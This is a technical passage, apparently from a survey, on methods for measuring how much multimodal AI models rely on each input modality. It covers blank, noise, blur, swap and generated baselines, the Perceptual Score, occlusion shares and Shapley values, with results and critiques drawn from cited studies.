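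A blank image can mislead in the same way. MiniCPM-V-4.5 changed its action on all 144 frames when given a blank image, but on only 1.4% of them when given a different scene, so its action hardly depended on which road the image showed.

The colour of the blank image can also affect results. *Grounded or Guessing?* (2026) trained a small classifier to predict whether a vision-language model's answer was correct by comparing the model's internal activity on the real image and on a blank one. Replacing the black image with a white one lowered the classifier's AUC by 12.3 points, and replacing it with random noise lowered it by 9.7. Black isn't necessarily the right baseline for an importance score, though. The classifier benefits from a strong contrast, and that contrast might come from the model reacting to blackness itself.

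*Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap* (2026) filled a model's empty image slots with zeros, repeated blank-space tokens, random numbers, or black or white images. Most results were about the same as with text alone, but in some settings both accuracy and the reliability of the model's stated confidence got worse.

Several baselines can agree even if they are not neutral. In *Beyond Local Surprise* (2026), a retrieval model ranked the right item in its top ten 41.8% of the time. Replacing the image embedding with zeros, random numbers or the average reduced this to 0%, 1% and 0%, respectively. The paper concludes that the model needs the image, but the model was not retrained on any of these replacements, so some of the drop may have occurred because they were unfamiliar.

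### Noise and blur

One way to simulate a missing modality is to replace its input with noise, meaning random values. Lotfinia and colleagues used one fixed noise image for every case and matched the mean and spread of its pixel values to those of the real X-rays. The image therefore has similar overall brightness and contrast to a real X-ray, but it does not look like one because it has no edges or shapes. They also tried a photograph of a cat, which has natural shapes but no medical information.

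Adding noise is different from replacing the image with noise. *Seeing without Looking* mixes an image $I$ with random noise $N$ as

$$I' = (1-p)I + pN.$$

Only $p = 1$ removes the image. At $p = 0.5$, every pixel keeps half of its original value, so the test measures how well the model tolerates a degraded image.

Blurring replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. It takes little compute and can test whether a model needs fine detail, but some information remains in the image. Covert and colleagues point out that large objects such as mountains remain visible after blurring and that the output still depends on the supposedly hidden pixels, so blurring does not meet their definition of removal.

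*Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) removes image information gradually. Besides blurring each image, it covers 25%, 50% and then 75% of the cells in an 8 × 8 grid with grey. For three models, answers that stayed the same at every level were right 74.4%, 76.6% and 57.6% of the time, while the models' overall accuracy with text alone was 34.8%, 37.8% and 34.2%. The stable answers may come from easier questions, but they may also rely on the parts of the image that remained visible, so an unchanged answer does not prove that a model ignored the image.

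### Bias from missing image regions

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) studied how the appearance of a replacement can distort predictions, an effect they call missingness bias. They removed small square patches from 10,000 photographs and compared two classifiers. They blacked out the patches for ResNet-50, a convolutional network, because it needs a complete rectangular image. ViT-S is a vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of tokens, so they could drop the tokens for the missing patches.

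When half of each image was blacked out, ResNet-50's predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, including "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". A photograph covered in black squares looks somewhat like a crossword, so the network seems to have classified the mask. Many of its predictions changed even when the least relevant patches were blacked out first. The transformer's predictions stayed spread across the classes, and those that changed were usually still related to the original prediction.

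Replacing black with the average colour or with random colours gave similar results. Blurring reduced the bias, but the researchers could still roughly recognise the contents of fully blurred photographs. They also ran LIME on ResNet-50 with eight baseline colours. The regions ranked most important agreed across colours only slightly better than random rankings would, so the explanation depended heavily on an arbitrary choice of colour.

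Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, found the same problem in medical models. One model detected a tumour in a complete brain scan but answered "healthy" when black patches covered irrelevant areas and left the tumour visible. They measure the bias as

$$\text{bias}(f) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\text{answer frequencies after removal} \,\|\, \text{answer frequencies before}\big),$$

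where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero if the two sets of frequencies match and grows as they diverge.

This measure can mislead when a whole modality is missing. Suppose 60% of patients are healthy and a model classifies everyone correctly. If it loses all its evidence, it should answer "healthy" every time. The frequency of that answer then rises from 60% to 100%, and the measure gives ln(1/0.6) ≈ 0.51, even though this is the model's best option. A shift in answers is clear evidence of bias only when the remaining input still supports the correct answer, as the visible tumour did.

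Sridhar and colleagues compared several remedies. Replacing patches with average values worked inconsistently. Built-in support for missing values sometimes increased the bias, as with XGBoost, a decision-tree method, on two medical datasets. Their own method leaves the model unchanged and corrects its output scores $z$ with a linear formula, $Wz + b$, fitted so that predictions on masked inputs match the original predictions on complete ones. It often matched or outperformed retraining, with far less computation. But because it adjusts only the outputs, it can't recover evidence that they no longer contain.

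### Training with randomly dropped modalities

Another remedy is to hide modalities at random during training, which makes omission a fairer test because the model has learned to work with missing inputs. *When More Modalities Hurt* (2026) does this for a model that diagnoses engine faults from text, sensor readings and fault codes. In each training batch, it sets each modality to zero with probability 0.2 and always keeps at least one. All three are present in about half the batches ($0.8^3 \approx 0.51$).

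The model can then learn that a block of zeros means "missing". Covert and colleagues show what this achieves under logarithmic loss. If $x_S$ contains the modalities that are present and $Y$ is the answer,

$$f(x_S, 0) \approx p(Y \mid X_S = x_S).$$

For example, if 30% of patients with a similar X-ray are ill, the prediction without laboratory values should be close to 0.3. Bai and colleagues also give their model a yes-or-no indicator for each modality, which distinguishes a missing value from a real zero.

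The test should represent a missing modality the same way training did. *Malformer* (2026), a malware detector, sets the output of its image branch to zero and gives its language-model branches an encoded empty string, in both training and testing. Accuracy fell by 0.4 percentage points without the image, 1.9 without text, 3.3 without the graph and 4.1 without audio. These losses are easier to attribute to missing evidence because the model was trained with the same placeholders.

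Training with modality dropout can greatly change the measured loss in performance. *AffectVerse* (2026), an emotion recognition system, had a gap of 5.12% between its performance with complete and incomplete inputs when trained without it. A dropout probability of 0.15 shrank the gap by 63% but lowered performance on complete inputs by 0.57%. A probability of 0.30 shrank the gap to 0.66% but lowered performance on complete inputs by 1.95%. Some of the original gap must have come from the model's inexperience with missing inputs. But dropout training also changes how much the model relies on each modality, so the new score can't show how much a model trained without dropout relies on them.

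A model trained with dropped modalities may also fail to make full use of the ones that remain. *Robust Multimodal Learning via Cross-Modal Proxy Tokens* (2025) estimates a stand-in for the missing modality from the available one. When every image was missing, this improved performance by 32.06% over ordinary training and by 11.55% over training with dropped modalities. The stand-in added no new evidence about the example, so the model trained with dropped modalities had left some of the text's information unused.

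### Swapping in another example's input

An analyst can also replace a modality with the same modality from another example. Permutation importance does this across the whole dataset, usually several times, by shuffling the modality among examples. Every inserted input is real, so the model can't mistake a blank placeholder, such as a black image, for meaningful content. The score measures how much the model depends on having the correct input.

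The replacement input can also point to a wrong answer, as the contradictory reports did with GPT-5. How misleading it is depends on how the analyst chooses it. If half of the patients are ill, a randomly chosen X-ray has the same label as the original about half the time, so random swaps mislead the model less than swaps for X-rays from the opposite class.

*EngIntervene* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) uses omission and swapping on the same questions to separate the effect of lost evidence from that of misleading evidence. Its 3,229 questions cover seven engineering fields and include images such as technical drawings, wiring diagrams and photographs of equipment. Models have to recognise components, explain how parts work together, diagnose faults, and judge or propose design changes. The recognition questions have four options. For the other tasks, an automatic grader checks written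 answers against a list of criteria, including critical errors that an answer must avoid.

The researchers tested five models with the correct images, with text alone, and with images from other questions of the same task type and engineering field. The wrong images were therefore plausible. The table gives each model's average score over the four tasks, in percent, and the losses in percentage points.

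| Model | Correct images | Text alone | Wrong images | Loss without images | Further loss with wrong images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 48.4 | 37.6 | 20.4 | 10.7 | 17.2 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 46.3 | 35.7 | 22.4 | 10.6 | 13.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 49.5 | 36.2 | 29.3 | 13.3 | 6.9 |
| Gemma 4-31B-IT | 48.0 | 38.6 | 18.5 | 9.5 | 20.0 |
| MiMo-VL-7B-RL | 39.2 | 31.4 | 27.7 | 7.8 | 3.7 |

Omission measures the loss of evidence. A swap measures that loss plus the harm done by misleading evidence:

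$$v(\text{correct}) - v(\text{wrong}) = \big[v(\text{correct}) - v(\text{none})\big] + \big[v(\text{none}) - v(\text{wrong})\big].$$

The two methods rank the models differently. Qwen3.8 gained the most from correct images, but its total loss under swapping, 20.2 points, was the fourth largest. Gemma 4 had the largest total loss, 29.5 points, although it gained less from correct images than any model except MiMo. Anyone who used only swaps would wrongly conclude that Gemma 4 benefits most from its images. Its loss was largest mainly because wrong images misled it more than they misled the other models.

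The results also vary by task. These are averages over the five models, in percent:

| Task | Correct images | Text alone | Wrong images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise components | 57.6 | 37.7 | 34.0 |
| Explain how parts work together | 37.8 | 26.7 | 10.7 |
| Diagnose faults | 39.4 | 32.0 | 18.0 |
| Judge or propose design changes | 50.4 | 47.1 | 32.0 |

Removing the images lowered every model's scores most on recognition questions and least on design-change questions. The design questions state the goal, the constraints and often the proposed change in words, so a model can earn partial credit without seeing the design. Under a stricter measure, which requires an answer to meet every condition without a critical error, average success on the design questions fell from 15.6% to 13.5% without images and to 7.9% with wrong ones.

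Wrong images lowered scores most when models had to explain how parts work together. The models described components and connections from the wrong image that had nothing to do with the question, which triggered the critical-error criteria. Some of the measured harm therefore depends on the grading. The multiple-choice questions have no such criteria, and the average score on them fell by less than four points. MiMo did slightly better on them with wrong images (35.2%) than with none (34.5%), so the harm appears in every model's overall average but not in every task.

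### Drawing a plausible replacement

A generative model can learn how modalities occur together and then produce replacements for the missing modality that fit the remaining inputs. The analyst draws several replacements, runs the original model on each and averages the predictions. This takes a lot of work and compute, because someone has to build and check the generator and run the model many times for every example. The method is useful for estimating what the model would predict on average if only the other modalities were known.

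A good generator can put back the evidence that the analyst meant to remove. If a report mentions pneumonia, the generator will probably produce an X-ray that shows pneumonia. The prediction will then hardly change, even if the model relies heavily on the image. A poor generator can also introduce errors.

*Characterizing the Predictive Impact of Modalities with Supervised Latent-Variable Modeling* (Madaan, Chopra and Cho, 2026) presents PRIMO, a system that represents only the part of a missing modality that matters for the prediction. It uses a short list of numbers instead of generating a full image or record. PRIMO draws many versions of this list that fit the available modality and measures how much the resulting predictions vary. Suppose half of the draws give a patient a 0.9 probability of dying and the other half give 0.1. The average prediction is 0.5, and each draw differs from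 it by 0.4, so the missing modality could matter a great deal. If every draw gave 0.5, collecting the missing modality would not change the prediction.

In hospital records, PRIMO found that demographic information was enough to predict mortality, but clinical measurements over time were essential for predicting respiratory diagnosis codes. The method can estimate how much a modality would affect the prediction for one patient before anyone collects that data, so it could help decide whether to order a test. However, PRIMO trains its own predictor, so its results do not describe a model already in use.

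### Retraining without the modality

To find out how well a model could do if it had never had the modality, the analyst has to train a new model without it. Jain and colleagues needed about 20 hours on four graphics processors to train ResNet-50, but only about 0.04 seconds to run it on 128 images. Training a separate model for every combination means training seven models for three modalities and 31 for five. The results also apply to the new models, not the original one.

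Okitani and Hagiwara (2026), in *Multimodal Person Concept Model for Person Identification under Varying Observation Conditions*, compared removing a modality at test time with retraining without it. Their system helps a robot recognise people from camera images, sound and transcripts of speech. It sorts unlabelled clips of six people into groups, then matches new clips to those groups. To remove a modality at test time, they kept the trained models and left that modality's term out of the matching calculation. To retrain, they formed the groups from scratch without that modality.

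| Modality removed | Accuracy on new clips, removal at test time | Quality of groups, retraining |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Image | 0.89 | 0.23 |
| Sound | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| Transcript | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The adjusted Rand index measures the quality of the groups. It is 1 if the groups match the real people exactly and about 0 if they match no better than chance. The two columns use different measures, so the sizes of their drops are not comparable. Removing sound at test time had no effect, because the image was enough to choose between existing groups, but removing it before training made the groups worse. Sound therefore helped the system learn to tell people apart, even though the trained system could do without it.

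The transcripts contributed nothing at test time and made the groups slightly worse. Okitani and Hagiwara suggest this was partly because the speech was in Japanese and the text encoder was trained mainly on English. The transcripts also affect the image's score. Groups formed from sound alone had a quality of 0.89, compared with 0.23 for sound and transcripts together. Much of the drop after removing the image therefore came from the transcripts, which the image had previously outweighed. The study had only six participants, so the exact values may not hold elsewhere.

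Retraining had the opposite effect in the simulation by Au and colleagues, where a new model compensated for the loss of a duplicated input that the original relied on heavily. *MultiModal Action Conditioned Video Generation* (2025) matches the person-identification study in finding that removing modalities at test time reduced accuracy very little compared with training without them. A new model can learn to compensate for a missing modality, but it also loses anything it would have learned about the others from that modality. Retraining can therefore give a higher or a lower score than removal at test time.

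The following table matches each method to the question it suits.

| Removal method | Question it suits | Cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | How well does this model work if the modality is unavailable? | One extra run per example | The model can't run or handles the gap badly |
| Omission after training with dropped modalities | How much evidence does a model lose if it is prepared for gaps? | One special training run | The training changes what the model relies on |
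| Zeros, average or blank input | How does the output differ from the output for this value? | One extra run per example | The value is unfamiliar or resembles a real class |
| Noise | Does the model need a meaningful input, or just any input? | One or more runs per example | The noise looks unlike any real input |
| Blur | Does the model need fine detail? | One run per level of blur | Large shapes remain visible |
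| Swap | How much does the model depend on having the correct input? | Several runs per example | The score includes harm from misleading evidence |
| Generated replacement | What would the model predict from the other modalities alone? | A generator and many runs per example | The generator makes errors or restores the removed evidence |
| Retraining | Is the modality worth collecting for a new model? | One training run per combination | The result does not describe the original model |

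## Scoring by removing one modality at a time

The simplest way to score a model's reliance on a modality is to remove that modality, keep the rest and record what changes. To compute the Perceptual Score, Gat and colleagues shuffle a whole modality and count the correct answers the model loses. Gapp and colleagues instead compute an occlusion score by masking a modality piece by piece and adding up how far the model's output moves, whether or not the output was right.

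### The Perceptual Score

The Perceptual Score is permutation importance applied to a whole modality, with accuracy as the measure. The analyst replaces modality $m$ several times with inputs from other test examples, subtracts the average accuracy after replacement from the original accuracy, and divides the difference by a constant $Z$, which makes scores easier to compare:

$$P(m) = \frac{\text{Acc}(M) - \text{Acc}(M \setminus \{m\})}{Z},$$

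where $\text{Acc}(M)$ is the accuracy with every modality intact and $\text{Acc}(M \setminus \{m\})$ is the average accuracy with $m$ shuffled. Gat and colleagues used five replacements per example and ran the whole calculation five times. With two modalities, that comes to 51 runs of the model per example. On VQAv2, a large set of questions about photographs, the repeated scores had standard deviations below half a point.

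### Two ways to normalise

If the most common answer is correct 90% of the time, even a perfect model can gain only 10 points of accuracy by using its inputs. Task normalisation therefore divides the drop in accuracy by the largest possible gain over the majority rate, $Z = 1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{majority}}$. Model normalisation divides it by the model's own accuracy, $Z = \text{Acc}(M)$, so that a model does not score higher merely because it is more accurate.

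The choice changes the ranking of four models on VQAv2, where the majority rate is 31.42%. All figures are percentages or percentage points.

| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with shuffled images | Drop | Task-normalised | Model-normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LXMERT | 68.97 | 36.46 | 32.51 | 47.4 | 47.2 |
| BAN | 65.67 | 35.09 | 30.58 | 44.6 | 46.6 |
| BUTD | 63.09 | 34.38 | 28.71 | 41.9 | 45.5 |
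| LMH | 54.33 | 27.90 | 26.43 | 38.5 | 48.6 |

LMH, which was designed to avoid guessing from the wording of a question, moves from last place to first. Both rankings are correct, because LXMERT gets more answers right as a result of the images, but LMH gets fewer right overall and a larger fraction of those depend on the images.

Gat and colleagues describe the model-normalised score as reflecting only how much a model considers a modality, but it still depends partly on the model's accuracy. Suppose the majority rate is 30%, and shuffling the images lowers one model's accuracy from 80% to 30% and another's from 50% to 30%. Both lose their entire gain over guessing the majority answer, yet their model-normalised scores are 50/80 ≈ 0.63 and 20/50 = 0.40. Dividing each drop by the model's gain over guessing would give both a score of 1. On VQAv2, this alternative score is 87% for LXMERT and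 115% for LMH. LMH scores above 100% because its accuracy with the wrong images is below the majority rate.

Normalisation also affects comparisons between types of question. Shuffling the images lowers LXMERT's accuracy by 20.72 points on yes-or-no questions and by 44.05 on questions that ask for neither a yes-or-no answer nor a number. But a guess is right about half the time on yes-or-no questions, so accuracy has less room to fall, and LXMERT's task-normalised scores for the two types are close, at 41.0 and 45.6. Gat and colleagues' conclusion that models mostly ignore the images on yes-or-no questions fits LMH better, with scores of 18.7 and 42.0.

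### What the score found in earlier models

These models predate today's large multimodal systems, so the results are mainly of historical interest, but they show how an analyst can use a low score. On VQA-CP, a version of the dataset rearranged so that the common answers differ between training and test questions, a model called CSS had the highest accuracy, 57.89%. Shuffling the images lowered its accuracy on yes-or-no questions by only 0.59 points, from 83.11% to 82.52%.

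Gat and colleagues looked for the reason in the questions with the lowest scores. For those starting with "has", the correct answer was always "no" in the training set and always "yes" in the test set. CSS creates extra training examples by masking objects or words and changing the answers, which made "yes" and "no" equally common in training. CSS then answered "yes" to every test question starting with "has". To test whether this new balance explained the model's success, the researchers trained LMH on the rebalanced answers without editing any image or question. Its accuracy rose from 52.23% to 57.54%, nearly matching CSS, which showed that the masked images and words had contributed very little.

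The evidence that CSS also relied unusually heavily on the questions is weaker. The paper reports a model-normalised question score of 86.3 for CSS, against 55.9 and 54.1 for the other two models, but dividing the drops by the accuracies in the same table gives about 86 for all three. The difference in image scores remains under the same calculation, which gives 37.0 for CSS and 44.8 and 48.0 for the others.

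SocialIQ asks a model to judge whether a proposed answer to a question about a video is correct. Always giving the more common judgement is right 57.14% of the time. The reference model published with the dataset reached 64.84% when Gat and colleagues reproduced it. Shuffling the answers lowered its accuracy by 8.11 points, compared with 1.05 for the videos and 0.52 for the questions. Shuffling the answers lowered the accuracy of a stronger model, FGA, by 10.27 points, which is its entire lead over always giving the more common judgement.

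These scores suggested that the answers alone might be enough. A classifier trained only on the answers reached 68.65%, beating both models that also had the video and the question. An off-the-shelf program that detects positive and negative sentiment reached 66.70% with no training on SocialIQ. FGA's task-normalised score for the answers was 24.0 on a scale of 100, which is about as high as a model with FGA's accuracy could get without falling below the guessing rate.

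The score also changed as expected when Gat and colleagues degraded an input. For a model that counts people in a crowd from a photograph and a sound recording, shuffling the sound lowered performance by 3.83 points with high-quality photographs and by 5.93 with low-quality ones. The paper gives the second drop as 9.93, but the two performance figures beside it differ by 5.93.

### Choosing the performance measure and the other inputs

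The same subtraction works with other measures of performance, but the choice of measure can change which model appears to rely more on a modality. In a visual dialogue task, models rank 100 candidate replies to a question about an image. One measure, MRR, rewards placing a single designated reply near the top, while another, NDCG, gives credit for several acceptable replies. Under MRR, the model-normalised scores for the question were 51.3 for FGA and 30.5 for a model called LS. Under NDCG, they were 45.1 for FGA and 63.1 for LS.

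The answer format also affects how large the drop in score appears. *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (2026) corrupts the text, video or audio given to current models. When all inputs were clean, two Qwen models scored 25 points lower without answer options than with them. The gap grew to over 60 points when two of the three inputs were corrupted. A multiple-choice test would therefore have understated the drop from corruption by more than 35 points, because the options help a model recover from missing evidence.

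An average can also hide the errors that matter most. *Loud or Silent?* measures both the average error and how often removing an input causes a critical clinical error. Removing the heart ultrasound caused many of these critical errors. Removing the ECG or the laboratory values had little effect on the average error, but these inputs ranked above the ultrasound for 56 and 44 of the 225 patients, respectively.

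Removing one modality at a time measures what that modality adds to the others, so its score can fall when the model gains new inputs. *Merit* (2026) decodes a listener's attention from EEG and scores an input by subtracting the accuracy with that input shuffled from the accuracy with intact data. With EEG as the only input, accuracy was 0.6915 and the EEG's score was 0.3971. Adding behavioural data raised accuracy to 0.8173 but lowered the EEG's score to 0.2217, below the 0.2866 for a representation of what the listener was looking at. The more accurate model was therefore a less useful test of what the EEG contributes. Shuffling all the inputs together would not have revealed this change, because the joint score rose to 0.5439.

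### The occlusion score

Gapp and colleagues wanted a score that does not depend on whether the model is right. Their procedure starts with the model's output for a complete case, such as a list of probabilities for 14 diseases. They divide each modality into parts, which are patches of an image, words of a report or entries in a table. They then mask one part at a time, run the model again and record the absolute change in every output. Let $f_c(x^k)$ be output $c$ for case $k$ of $N$, and let $x^k_{i,l}$ be the same case with part $l$ of modality $i$ masked. If modality $i$ has $h_i$ parts, its total effect and its share are

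$$D_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\sum_{l=1}^{h_i}\sum_c \left| f_c(x^k) - f_c(x^k_{i,l}) \right|, \qquad m_i = \frac{D_i}{\sum_j D_j}.$$

For example, if masking each of four image patches changes the model's single output by 0.10, 0.05, 0.05 and 0, the image's total is 0.20. If masking each of three words changes it by 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10, the text's total is 0.60. The image's share is then 0.20/0.80 = 0.25.

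Masking replaces a patch with the average pixel value of its own image, and a number in a table with the dataset average. For yes-or-no entries, the paper recommends a two-digit code, so that (0, 0) can mean neither yes nor no. The procedure is slow because every part needs its own run. A patient with an eye photograph of 240 patches and a record of seven entries needs 248 runs.

Adding up the changes over all outputs can hide an effect on one of them. In a chest X-ray case where the correct finding was a medical device, the word "catheter" had the largest effect of any word on the output for devices. Its average effect over all 14 outputs was the smallest of any word, while "no" and "acute" had the largest. For a user interested in one diagnosis, a score computed for that output alone is more useful.

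Gapp and colleagues applied the score to three medical datasets. Open-I has chest X-rays and written reports from 3,677 patients, and the models predict whether each patient has any of 12 diseases, support devices or no finding. BRSET has 16,266 photographs of the retina with patient records, and the models use both to diagnose eye disease. Hecktor 22 has CT scans and clinical tables for head and neck cancer, and the models predict the time to relapse for 444 patients.

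Each model processes images with either a ResNet or a vision transformer (ViT), and text or tables with either LLaMA II (a language model) or an MLP (a simple neural network). Performance below is the AUC for Open-I and BRSET, and the concordance index for Hecktor 22. The concordance index is the chance that a model puts two patients' outcomes in the right order. Guessing gives 0.5 on both measures.

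| Dataset and model | Image share | Performance, both inputs | Image alone | Text or table alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-I, ViT and LLaMA II | 0.13 | 0.966 | 0.629 | 0.941 |
| Open-I, ResNet and LLaMA II | 0.18 | 0.927 | 0.677 | 0.941 |
| Open-I, ViT-MLP | 0.02 | 0.904 | 0.629 | 0.921 |
| Open-I, ResNet-MLP | 0.59 | 0.892 | 0.677 | 0.921 |
| BRSET, ViT-MLP | 0.67 | 0.798 | 0.724 | 0.669 |
| BRSET, ResNet-MLP | 0.92 | 0.907 | 0.899 | 0.669 |
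| Hecktor 22, ViT-MLP | 0.00 | 0.605 | 0.678 | 0.572 |
| Hecktor 22, ResNet-MLP | 0.65 | 0.705 | 0.709 | 0.572 |

The most useful result is for the ViT-MLP on Hecktor 22, where the scans had a share of 0.00 and the table 1.00. A separate ViT trained on the scans alone reached 0.678, so the scans contained usable information, but the combined model reached only 0.605, close to the 0.572 of the table alone. The performance figures show that combining the inputs failed, and the occlusion score adds a likely reason: the combined model had stopped responding to the scans. With only 89 test patients, the exact performance figures are uncertain.

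Gapp and colleagues suggest that modalities with larger shares also tend to perform better alone, though they note that this is not a formal validation. The pattern holds for six of the eight models in the table; the exceptions are the Hecktor 22 ViT-MLP and the Open-I ResNet-MLP. In the Open-I model, the image receives 0.59 of the credit, although an image-only ResNet has an AUC of 0.677 and a text-only MLP reaches 0.921. The model might rely too much on a weak input, which would explain why it performs worse than the text-only MLP. Or the method might overstate the image's share.

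### Whether patch size matters

The claim that larger patches hardly change the result does not hold for the Open-I ResNet-MLP, as an appendix to the preprint shows. Gapp and colleagues divided each X-ray into 1 to 256 patches and each report into 1 to 32 parts, then computed the shares for 36 combinations. With 16 parts in each modality, the image's share was 0.24. It was 0.59 in the main experiment, which used 196 patches and masked the report one word at a time. The way the inputs are divided therefore changes which modality appears to matter more.

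Cutting the image into more patches raised its share, while cutting the report into more parts lowered the text's share. Adding up the effects of hiding each part separately can underestimate or overestimate the effect of hiding a whole block at once. Here the sum seems to be too high for the image, because small reactions to many patches add up, and too low for the text, because when one word is hidden, others still convey the same finding.

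The appendix calls the results at either extreme overestimates and recommends splitting every modality into the same number of parts, half of the smallest maximum available, which gives 16 here. But nobody knows this model's true share, so the experiment can't show that 0.24 is closer to it than 0.59 is. The authors also chose this model for the test because it seemed to use its inputs in a fairly balanced way, an impression that depends on the number of patches. It is safer to report the share for several patch sizes, including one patch that covers the whole image.

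Comparing models that use identical patches avoids only part of this problem. In every pairing in the table, the model with a ResNet has a higher image share than the one with a ViT. The ResNets also did better from images alone, which may explain their higher shares. However, Jain and colleagues found that masked patches distort a ResNet's predictions more than a ViT's, which would also raise the ResNets' shares. Gapp and colleagues acknowledge that an output may change because a masked input is unfamiliar, and that filling masks with average values reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it.

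### Lost accuracy and changed outputs

An invented example with four patients shows how much the two kinds of measurement can differ. The model chooses between two diagnoses, so it is right when it gives the correct one a probability above 0.5.

| Patient | Probability of correct diagnosis with X-ray | Without X-ray | Change in accuracy | Change in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0 | +0.40 |
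| B | 0.52 | 0.48 | +1 | +0.04 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0 | +0.25 |
| D | 0.45 | 0.60 | −1 | −0.15 |

The average absolute change in probability is 0.21, which shows that the model uses the X-ray even though the average change in accuracy is zero. It doesn't show that the X-ray moved the model away from the right diagnosis for patient D. The average signed change is +0.135, so on balance the X-ray moves the model towards the right diagnosis. Calculating the signed change requires the correct answers, as does a score based on the loss.

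In *MM-SHAP*, Parcalabescu and Frank (2022) object to accuracy-based scores mainly because of cases like Patient C. If a model is wrong both with and without an input, the input's score is zero, even if it strongly affected the prediction. Such scores are therefore of little use for models that perform poorly, for instance on a task they were not trained for.

Their other objection concerns tasks in which a model judges whether a caption matches a picture. Given a photograph of a dog and a caption about a cat, the model needs both the photograph and the caption to answer "no match". If the analyst swaps in another photograph, the pair still doesn't match and the answer is still correct, so the photograph scores zero. This is a problem for individual examples and for test sets of mismatched pairs. In a balanced test set, though, a perfect model's accuracy would fall from 100% to 50%, because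 it would now reject the matching pairs too. Task normalisation divides that drop by 50 points, which gives the photographs the maximum score of 1.

For the mismatched pair, measuring the output has the same problem as measuring accuracy. The probability of a match is close to zero with either photograph, so it hardly changes. Masking individual words or patches could reveal more, since a caption with the word "cat" hidden might fit the dog.

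Parcalabescu and Frank also attribute a conflict in the literature to the use of accuracy. Gat and colleagues found that models rely more on text, while Frank and colleagues (2021), a separate group, found that they rely more on images. But Gat and colleagues swapped inputs and measured performance on ordinary tasks, while Frank and colleagues deleted inputs and tested how well models predicted hidden words and image regions. The studies also shared only one model, LXMERT. Any of these differences could explain the conflict.

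Because scores based on outputs need no correct answers, a system can compute them while it is running. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Dynamic Multimodal Fusion*, use one to adjust how a model combines its inputs. They drop each modality $m$, add up the absolute changes in the model's raw class scores to get $d^m$, and compute

$$\alpha^m = n\,\frac{d^m}{\sum_j d^j},$$

where $n$ is the number of modalities, so a value of 1 means an equal share. The model then weights each modality in proportion to $1/(\rho^m \alpha^m)$, where $\rho^m$ is an estimate of its noise. If removing the sound changes the class scores by 6 and removing the video changes them by 2, the values of $\alpha$ are 1.5 and 0.5. With equal noise, the sound gets a weight of 0.25 and the video 0.75.

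This is meant to stop a model from penalising a modality twice, once for being harder to learn from and again for being noisy. But a large output change can come from either a habit acquired in training or justified reliance on the better input, and the formula reduces the weight in both cases. *Which Modality Decides?* (2026) also proposes using reliance to monitor deployed models, but leaves open whether unusual reliance reveals confident errors that other warning signs miss.

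### Negative scores and shares that add up to one

A negative Perceptual Score can mean that a modality misleads the model, but a score only slightly below zero can also be noise. Gat and colleagues created artificial data in which each of two inputs carried a number and the answer depended on whether their product was positive, so neither input was useful alone. A neural network answered perfectly, and each input scored about 50 points. A logistic regression, which can't represent a product, was 48% accurate, and the inputs scored −0.9 and −2.0.

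The standard deviations of those negative scores, 0.2 and 0.3, measure only how much the result varies between shuffles of the same 1,000 test examples, so they don't show that the effects are real. The logistic regression performed at chance, and an accuracy near 50% on 1,000 examples has a standard error of about 1.6 points.

The occlusion score uses absolute changes and cannot be negative, so a modality that only makes predictions worse still gets a positive share. The score also counts responses to inputs that seem unlikely to improve predictions. In the ViT-MLP for retinal photographs, for example, the entry for left or right eye accounted for 10.0% of the response to the patient record, more than the 7.6% for the patient's other illnesses.

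Dividing signed scores by their total doesn't work because the resulting shares can be negative or exceed 100%. If removing one input lowers accuracy by 10 points and removing another raises it by 2, their shares are 10/8 = 125% and −2/8 = −25%.

Even when every score is positive, shares don't show how the inputs work together. Shuffling the images lowers LXMERT's accuracy on VQAv2 by 32.51 points, and shuffling the questions lowers it by 41.56. These drops add up to 74.07 points, more than its total accuracy of 68.97, because many answers require both inputs and each score counts them in full. In the artificial data, removing either input eliminates all 50 points that the neural network gains over guessing. Its shares would be 50% each, the same as for a model that adds up two independent and equally useful clues, even though removing one input would only weaken that model.

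Shares can reverse a comparison. Shuffling the images lowers LXMERT's score by less than half as many points on yes-or-no questions as on questions whose answers are neither yes, no, nor a number. Yet the image's share of the two drops is higher on yes-or-no questions, at 49% compared with 43%, only because the drop from shuffling the questions shrinks by an even larger proportion.

*Quantifying Modality Contributions via Disentangling Multimodal Representations* objects that a drop in accuracy mixes what a modality contributes by itself with what it contributes in combination with others. It instead estimates the information that only modality $i$ provides, $U_i$, separately from shared and joint information. But its final score, $U_i / \sum_j U_j$, is also a share, and it leaves out joint information. If the answer is "yes" exactly when two yes-or-no inputs differ, neither input provides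 any information alone. Both values of $U_i$ are then zero and the share is 0/0, even though the model needs both inputs to answer.

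## Sharing credit by removing combinations of modalities

Removing modalities one at a time can make useful inputs look worthless, or credit the same gain twice. Two hypothetical models illustrate both problems. Each chooses between two equally common diagnoses, so guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5. Model A can make the diagnosis from either of its two modalities, while Model B needs both.

| Modalities present | Accuracy of model A (either suffices) | Accuracy of model B (needs both) |
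|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| First only | 1 | 0.5 |
| Second only | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Together, the two modalities raise each model's accuracy by 0.5. Removing either modality alone from model A doesn't lower its accuracy, so both modalities score 0 and neither gets credit for the gain. Removing either one from model B lowers its accuracy by 0.5, so the scores add up to 1, twice the actual gain. Someone who saw only model A's scores might discard both modalities, which would reduce its accuracy to chance.

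### Averaging over all orders

Shapley values divide the gain among the modalities so that the shares add up to the total. Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a fair way to share a payout among cooperating players. Here the modalities are the players and accuracy is the payout. The analyst starts with no modalities, adds them one at a time and credits each with the resulting change in accuracy. The credit depends on the order, so the analyst averages each modality's credit over all orders.

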